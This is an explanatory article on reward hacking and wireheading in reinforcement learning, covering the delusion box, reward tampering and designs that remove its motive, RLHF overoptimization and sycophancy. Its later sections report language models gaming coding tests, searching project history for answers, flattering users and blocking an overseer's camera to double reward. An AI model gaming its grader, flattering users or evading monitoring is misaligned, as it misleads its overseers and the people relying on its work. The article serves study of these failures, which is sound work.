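# Reward hacking and wireheading in reinforcement learning agents

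## What reward hacking and wireheading mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns or plans its behaviour from a reward signal, a number that scores what it does. Reward hacking means getting a high reward signal without doing the task the designers intended. Wireheading is the extreme case, in which the agent takes direct control of its own reward signal, like a student who skips the course and breaks into the school's computer to enter the grade.

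Reward hacking and wireheading both arise from using a number to stand in for what the designers want done (the intended task). A learning algorithm needs a number to learn from, so the designers write a reward function, a rule or program that turns information about what happened into the reward signal. They hope that more reward will mean more of the task done.

### How reinforcement learning works

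At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner trained by reinforcement learning receives an observation, such as a camera image or a dirt-sensor reading, and takes an action, such as turning, driving forward or switching on the suction. It then receives a reward, say one point for every gram of dirt that enters its container, and a new observation that depends partly on its action. The robot's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its observations so far, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the robot's return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its average return. Reinforcement learning searches for policies with a high $J$, which is defined by the rewards the robot receives and not by how clean the carpet is.

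Two kinds of system fit this description. The first is a planning agent, which uses a model of its surroundings to predict how much reward each course of action would bring, then takes the best one. It will follow any route to more reward that its model finds, including routes that neither it nor anyone else has tried. The second is a neural network trained with reward. A separate training algorithm reads the reward and adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions that came before high reward more likely. The network itself doesn't need to receive the reward, so it may learn a habit of driving towards dark specks without any internal representation of points.

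Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make the same point about language models: a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal representation of reward. They cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Classical arguments about wireheading concern planners, whereas today's language models are networks shaped by reward. Much of the dispute is about whether such a network can become something like a planner with reward as its goal.

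For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model trains against its scores. This is useful because, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to specify it. The reward can still be wrong, however, because it now depends on human judgements and the reward model's predictions of them. In an early experiment with this method, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the human judge by hovering between the object and the camera.

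Another training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses tasks that a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task. A checker compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against a suite of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method needs no human judge or reward model, but a model can reach a correct final answer through a bad derivation. A test suite also checks only some of what a program does, so a model can cheat on coding tests. The grader is whatever scores the output, whether a reward model, a test suite or another language model.

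### The 2015 research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* had already printed in 2015, is an early and widely endorsed statement of the danger. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted it with input from participants in a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed the open letter that grew out of it.

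The three list validity among the short-term priorities, meaning how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences. They distinguish it from verification, which means proving that a system meets those requirements. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong requirement.

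Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, an example from the 2010 edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. If the robot can empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and dump it again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. They add that proof doesn't help here because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

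Even the repaired requirement can be exploited, because the robot can only go by its sensors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no messes. It might disable its own vision, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through.

The long-term part of the 2015 text goes further in a single sentence. It predicts that once systems become very capable and general, something like Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target) will occur, in which "sophisticated agents attempt to manipulate or directly control their reward signals". It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for this and offers no argument of its own. An agent could do this even if its reward function described the task perfectly.

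In response, they proposed research on systems that learn values while running. Their leading candidate was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches a more or less rational actor and infers its preferences. They also mentioned other models of how people think, methods that imitate how humans acquire ethical values, and Bostrom's review of ways to specify goals indirectly. They did not explain why any of this would stop an agent from seizing its reward signal. Presumably they thought that an agent that treats human behaviour as evidence about its goal gains nothing by corrupting that evidence. RLHF also learns its target from people, but it does not obviously have that property, because the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score and can still do so in unintended ways.

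### The rats behind the word

"Wireheading" goes back to an accident in a Montreal laboratory. James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, tried to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain and missed. Norgren (2015), a former graduate student of Olds, writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds switched on the current from time to time while the rat wandered about a table top, and noticed that it kept returning to where the current had come on. When he changed the place, the rat's preference changed too.

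Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats turn on the current themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat in their 1954 experiment had three hours with a lever that sent current into its brain, then half an hour with the current off. Olds and Milner compared how much of the time the rat spent pressing in each period. With the electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, rats pressed persistently for the current alone. At other sites they avoided it, and at many it made no difference.

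The best-known details come from Olds's 1956 article, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. A rat that had gone a day without food was placed on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right arm, it received an electric current to its brain. It stopped there every time and never reached the food. The first rat given a lever stimulated itself about once every five seconds. The term "wirehead" came later, from Larry Niven's 1969 science fiction, where it means a person with a wire to the brain's pleasure centre.

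The experiments resemble wireheading in machines because the current supplies the reward directly, bypassing the food that reward normally tracks. But the experimenters installed the wire, and the rats learned to use it only after it had delivered reward. When the current was turned off, Olds's rat pressed the lever about seven more times and fell asleep. No rat foresaw the benefit of a wire and went looking for one. The experiments are therefore fair evidence about a learner that has already stumbled on direct control of its reward, but weak evidence about whether a planner would seek it out.

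### Sorting the terms

Specification gaming is reward hacking that exploits a flaw in what is rewarded and leaves the reward process untouched. The dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner is one example. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real example in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face while the sensors and reward function worked as built.

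Reward tampering is reward hacking that interferes with the reward process itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In their hypothetical example of the first, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. As an example of the second, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver, make itself appear to be at the destination, and stop driving. The car's reward function is intact and computes correctly, but from false information. The extreme case of input tampering is the delusion box, an imaginary device proposed by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent rewrite all its inputs, including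 its reward.

Reward-seeking differs from gaming and tampering because it concerns what guides a model's behaviour, not how the reward came about. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, even against what users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, proposes this definition and gives an example. The researchers asked a partly trained model for a random odd number and let it see a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

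Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A network may have learned a shortcut that gets reward without having any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker behaves well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as a reward-seeker if it tries to satisfy the grader for some further end, such as avoiding modification. Others define the term more narrowly. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the task it is working on.

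Usage of the other terms varies too. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. They define it as a case where an easy trick maximises the objective as written but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent", and they call it a generalisation of wireheading. Their examples range from a robot that makes messes in order to clean them up to an agent that exploits a memory bug in its reward function. They group these together because the agent has no reason to distinguish them, since the bug is part of how its environment works. Krakovna and colleagues also treat tampering as a kind of specification gaming, but Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering.

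The practical reason to distinguish gaming from tampering is that a better reward function can, in principle, prevent gaming but does not protect against an agent that replaces the function. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, however, find the boundary imprecise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 conference paper. If the description of the world used by the reward function includes the effects of tampering, the function could penalise tampering, and failing to do so would be another flaw in what it rewards.

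Their own definition ignores the boundary and compares two reward functions, the proxy that the agent optimises and the true one. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

so that a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is the reverse. Suppose an owner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen, and rewards a robot for the attic alone. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1, and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would much prefer the two rooms. With a reward for both attic and bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

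That favorable case depends on the short list of policies, in which the robot either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy that chooses its actions by probabilities is allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives all policies the same value or both rank the policies in the same order. They acknowledge that this standard is strict, since a single possible reversal in the ranking makes a pair hackable, however unlikely training is to find it.

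The term "reward hacking" has a further ambiguity when applied to language models. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. A model that learns to flatter because its reward model favours flattery is exploiting a faulty reward. A model is task gaming if it is asked for a haiku, told that the grade depends on syllables and the number of nature words, and answers with "tree" five times followed by more such nouns. The two often occur together, but the haiku alone is not evidence that training ever rewarded such answers. People who call both behaviours reward hacking may therefore assume a cause they have not established.

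Theorists disagree about whether a sufficiently capable agent would seize control of its reward signal, or whether a suitable design would give it no motive to do so. Researchers who study language models disagree about why the models cheat, especially how much faulty training rewards are to blame. Separately, researchers have only recently begun to measure whether any of these models wants reward or has merely been shaped by it.

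## Why a reward-maximising agent would take control of its reward, and designs that remove the motive

The 2015 research priorities predicted that sophisticated agents would try to control their reward signals, but gave no argument. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had already given one. Its agent is an idealised planner based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal agent. The agent assigns a probability to every computable environment that fits its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total of future utility. For a reinforcement learner, the utility of each step is the reward, a number between 0 and 1.

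### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put a delusion box between the world and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. The box runs this program on each observation from the world, and the agent receives the output. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can write a program that changes the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged.

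The agent isn't certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that it does, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects, if the box exists, from carrying on without it. Trying to use the box brings a reward of 1 if the box is there and at worst nothing if it isn't, so it is worth at least $P$. Ignoring the box brings $r$ if the box is there and at best 1 if it isn't, so it is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

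$$P > Pr + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 out of 1 from honest work uses the delusion box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If it averages 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. The threshold is below 100% whenever honest work earns less than the maximum reward, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach it. The agent might well switch earlier, because the calculation uses assumptions that favour honest work wherever there is doubt.

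Replacing reward with another goal doesn't necessarily remove the motive to take control. Suppose an agent has a box that lets it write its own observations. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is some condition on its observations, uses the box to feed itself the shortest series of observations that meets the condition. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly, uses the box to make its observations trivial to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, does not keep using the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

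So far the agent has risked nothing by staying in the box. Ring and Orseau then make it mortal by storing its code in the world, where the environment can rewrite it. In the case they analyse, the code can change only into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. Only the intact agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, so maximising reward amounts to keeping the code intact, and the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. It has overwritten only its reward, so it can still watch the world for threats.

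These arguments rest on strong idealisations. No computer could run the agent, and in the mortal case its code runs on an infinitely fast device outside the world. The survival result also assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works, and Ring and Orseau extend it to learning agents only as a reasonable guess. The most important assumption is that the agent maximises its reward signal. Whether training a network with reward produces such an agent is a separate dispute.

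Real learning algorithms can also go wrong where an ideal planner would not. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds on tasks such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The agents earned extra reward for relieving three artificial needs, and some had an action that reset the needs directly. The extra reward was capped at 0.75 per episode, and on every layout Metoyer sampled, an agent could earn more than that by solving the task. The best plan found was to use the reset once or twice and still solve the task. Yet in the key-and-door task, only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset succeeded, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The trained policies were still close to random, so these agents had not worked out a plan to seize their reward. The result is evidence that easy tampering can ruin learning, but it is only weak evidence about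 what a competent planner would want.

### Ruling out a motive with a diagram

Everitt and colleagues, in work first released in 2019 and revised in 2021, looked for designs that give even a very capable agent no reason to tamper with its reward. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the state of the world and the rewards it is maximising. Arrows show which of these can affect which. An agent has a motive to tamper with its reward function as a means to more reward only if its action can affect the function and the function can affect a reward it is maximising. The motive is therefore absent if the diagram has no path of arrows from the action, through the function, to such a reward.

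A diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing *can* depend on another. For instance, if the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent gains nothing by tampering, even though the path is there.

Their main example is a grid world with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The designers want the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. At each step the agent receives

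$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter $\theta$ is either +1 or −1, and flips when the agent steps on a particular tile. The reward function starts out wrong, with rocks worth +1 and diamonds −1. Another tile represents the user, who corrects both parameters when the agent steps on that tile.

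A standard reinforcement learner sets both parameters to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. It observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended function would give 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that accepted the user's correction and delivered only the diamond would observe a reward of just 1 per step, which is also the intended reward.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

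One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step $k$ the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores the predictions with the reward function it has at step $k$. It maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ specifies the reward function at that step. Rewriting the function no longer raises the score directly, because the new version isn't used to calculate it and the agent can't retroactively change the version it had at step $k$.

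The reward function may still change later, and the agent's later actions will then serve a different goal. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this. One is for the agent to take such changes into account when it plans. It then foresees that it will stop gathering rocks if the user corrects it, which is a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers both rocks. It observes a reward of 2 per step, but the intended reward is −2, so the designers would have been better off with the agent that tampered with its reward.

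The other kind of agent ignores the changes and plans as if its present reward function would govern everything it does later. It has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the parameter tiles. It sets off to collect rocks, crosses the user's tile because it is on the way, and then gathers the diamond as intended. This agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it, so the good outcome depends on the user getting a chance to step in. An agent that plans around changes is better if the greater danger is that an accident will damage a good reward function.

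Some standard algorithms may already differ in whether they have this motive. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen actions may be overridden. Q-learning ignores the overriding and Sarsa adapts to it, though one natural generalisation of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning.

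These designs remove the motive only under assumptions that are easy to miss. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not its own parameters. If the agent plans around changes to its reward function, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

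### Learning the intended reward

Another approach treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact, which the agent can't change, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the intended reward is for diamonds, and gathers the diamond. Its only remaining motive regarding the evidence is to get more. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

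Using reward as evidence of what is valuable only works if the agent understands how that evidence could be false. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the example of a chess agent that uses its reward to learn which positions are valuable. It assigns two-thirds probability to the hypothesis that a loss is worth −1 and one-third to the hypothesis that a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show +1. Only the second hypothesis allows a reward of +1 after a loss, so an agent that takes the reward at face value would become certain that losing is good. It foresees this and values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for playing on, so it chooses the evidence that makes its goal easy. Everitt and Hutter add that straightforward versions of inverse reinforcement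 learning, the leading candidate in 2015, have the same weakness.

Their remedy is to forbid any action for which two forecasts of the observed reward disagree. The agent makes one forecast directly and derives the other from its separate beliefs about what is valuable. If it rigs the sensor, it is certain to observe a reward of +1, but its beliefs about value give that reward a probability of only one-third, so rigging is forbidden. Under those beliefs, losing with the sensor intact has an expected value of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent tries not to lose.

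In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, an agent constrained by the rule could choose only states with a working sensor. The rule is attractive because its designers didn't need to list which actions count as wireheading. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensors work properly. Everitt and Hutter did not show how to guarantee that agreement in general.

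Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't need a full account of how evidence goes wrong. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

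### Faked inputs

An agent can feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program would still use the delusion box. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with these pictures and walking to the goal area.

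Bill Hibbard proposes rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world rather than what it sees. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can remember doing so, and an accurate model of the world would not then include a new diamond. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a simple world with three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the hidden variable. It can infer the hidden variable from the other two, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the usual pattern breaks, so it has to keep observing them. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone, because if it overwrote them it would gradually lose track of the hidden variable and its expected score would fall towards 0.5, the result of guessing.

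The protection in this example depends on the world being partly unpredictable, because an agent that had learned the pattern of a fully predictable world would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard gives examples rather than a general proof, and his method requires the designers to describe what they value in a way that matches something in the model the agent later learns. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the model must be accurate, but argues that an agent without an accurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

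Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly. If it doesn't, the agent might get reward by entering a belief state that the function misreads. Retraining the agent's model creates a similar problem. A 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 might be stored as (0.9, 0.1) before the update and as (0.1, 0.9) after it, and an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. The agent can again either plan around such changes or ignore them, and only an agent that ignores them has no motive to interfere with its own model. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, since its beliefs can't contain more information than its history does.

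### From designs to working algorithms

Even in combination, these designs do not supply a good reward function. An agent with no incentive to tamper will still dump dirt and clean it up again if its reward function favours that. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues also listed practical, scalable algorithms as future work. Researchers have since made some progress on such algorithms, mostly in small simulated worlds.

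Everitt, Kumar and Hutter included an early test in the original work, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They used a grid where the agent could change the rules by pushing words. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The alternative agent learned separate values for rocks and diamonds, pursued whichever the current rule favoured, and did not tamper. It earned less observed reward than the standard agent but did much better at the intended task.

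*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks. When an experience brings a reward that differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicted, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. One test used a rocks-and-diamonds grid with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, ordinary learners hacked the reward, while the new method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

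The method needs a starting set of experiences that contains no hacking, and without one it did no better than an ordinary learner. In a grid where a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, the method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket. Hibbard likewise required an accurate model. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model learned from clean data worked equally well, so the more elaborate check was often unnecessary. The check also wouldn't stop an agent from exploiting a reward that was wrong from the start, such as points for collecting boosts in a boat race.

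A different approach changes which action gets the credit for a corrupted score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, considered a supervisor who rates actions, and an agent that can press a button to inflate the ratings. In ordinary training the agent takes an action and learns from the rating of that same action, so pressing the button gets credit for the inflation. In their scheme, the agent takes one action $a$ and asks for a rating of another, $k$, which it draws independently from the same policy $\pi$. If the true rating is $\delta(s,k)$ and tampering adds an amount $c$, the average update to the policy is

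$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The term with $c$ vanishes because $c$ does not depend on $k$, and $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely, averages to zero over the policy's choices. Inflating the ratings therefore does not favour any action. In a simulated 3D world, standard agents tampered, while the decoupled agents did not and still performed the task well. The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, which excludes many realistic cases, such as an agent raising the ratings of particular actions. It also requires a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term consequences in advance.

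*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", also relies on a supervisor's foresight. Training counts only near-term reward, and an overseer who can see further ahead scores each step. In one test, an agent gets reward for pushing a box into a hole, and it can collect the reward twice if it first blocks the camera watching it. Blocking the camera brings extra reward only later, so MONA gives the agent no credit for it unless the overseer approves. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the data released with the original work, ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking. MONA with a perfect overseer produced none, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

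Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. With the best of these, the agent again did no hacking, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may be due more to the short training than to the learned overseer.

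## Why language models trained by reinforcement cheat their rewards

The agents in the previous section cheat because they plan for reward, but a language model can cheat without such a plan. Training makes outputs that scored well more likely, so if flattery or doctored tests score well, the model will produce more of them.

### When a better score means a worse answer

In RLHF, the reward model $r_\phi$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, because one score has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else. Answers of very different quality can therefore get the same score.

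The scores are also least reliable for answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The usual training objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the trained model's own answers. If the trained model typically assigns its answers 20 times the probability the starting model does, the divergence is about $\ln 20 \approx 3$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given increase in divergence.

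Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how real quality changes with this drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score during reinforcement learning roughly followed

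$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The slope, $a - b - b\ln d$, is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and that is the peak. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The true score peaks at $d = e \approx 2.7$, a divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. By $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a divergence of about 55, the whole gain has gone, although the smaller reward model still rates the answers well above the original ones.

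Larger reward models and more preference data gave a higher peak, but the drift penalty did not. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, so it could keep a model from passing the peak but could not raise the curve.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported it in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole. The observed reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. On problems without the loophole, the reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training data, and reached zero after two.

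Deng and colleagues avoided the collapse, at least in this small case. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, identified the main directions in which its parameters moved, and then confined reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53. Like the method of Opryshko and colleagues, theirs requires some clean data.

### Sycophancy

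Gao and colleagues treated their large reward model as the truth, so their curve leaves out mistakes in human judgement. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes partly from such mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Even a reward model that predicted human preferences perfectly would therefore sometimes reward sycophancy.

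In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users heavily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A consistent bias like this one does more damage than scattered errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In many of the runs, another language model graded the answers. When a grader wrongly rewarded a single answer, the trained model memorised it for that question, but this hardly affected its answers to new questions.

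Grading errors that affected a whole kind of question did carry over to new questions. One strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before training. When "I don't know" was blocked, it got 94% of them right, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a related test, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. People's preference for agreement is also a consistent bias, so models unsurprisingly turn it into a general habit.

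### Passing the test without solving the problem

Flattery doesn't help a coding model pass an automatic test, but the model can pass by writing a program that handles only the tested cases, interfering with the tests, or finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. CyberScoop reports that when users challenged the models about it, fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong.

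Current models differ widely in how often they do this. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates below for the two Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

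| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's count includes behavior other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using. That could be carelessness as easily as gaming. Still, the models' results on the same scenarios differ by a factor of nearly eighty, and by almost eight among Google's three models alone, which calls for an explanation.

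### A learned habit, or the result of optimising any proxy?

Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that models learn to cheat in training environments that leak the answers. Developers build many of these environments from public software projects. They restore a project to its state before a known fix, ask the model to write the fix, and test the result. If they do this carelessly, the original fix remains in the project's records. A model that copies it from there passes every test, and training then reinforces searching for the fix.

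Gui tested eight models on 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per task. Nearly all the models searched for later versions of the code, even though Gui had removed them all and the environment had no network access. The models usually made an honest attempt first. When it stalled, they looked through the project's history, then its raw storage, and finally the rest of the disk. Models tried to cheat on all but two tasks, both among the easier ones by Gui's measure. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, did nothing that he counted as cheating.

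Models from several companies probably ran such similar and specialised searches in an empty environment because searching had earned them reward before. The Opus 4.8 result also shows that a capable model need not behave this way. If many training environments leak in the same way, the flaw is consistent, and consistent flaws are the kind that spread to new questions in Yue and Vance's experiments.

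But Gui trained no models, and the companies' training environments are private. One model reasoned during a run that benchmarks often copy a project at an earlier point and may still contain the fix. It could have worked that out from general knowledge, since people discuss such leaks openly. Some of the behaviour Gui counted, such as listing installed software, is also hard to tell apart from ordinary engineering.

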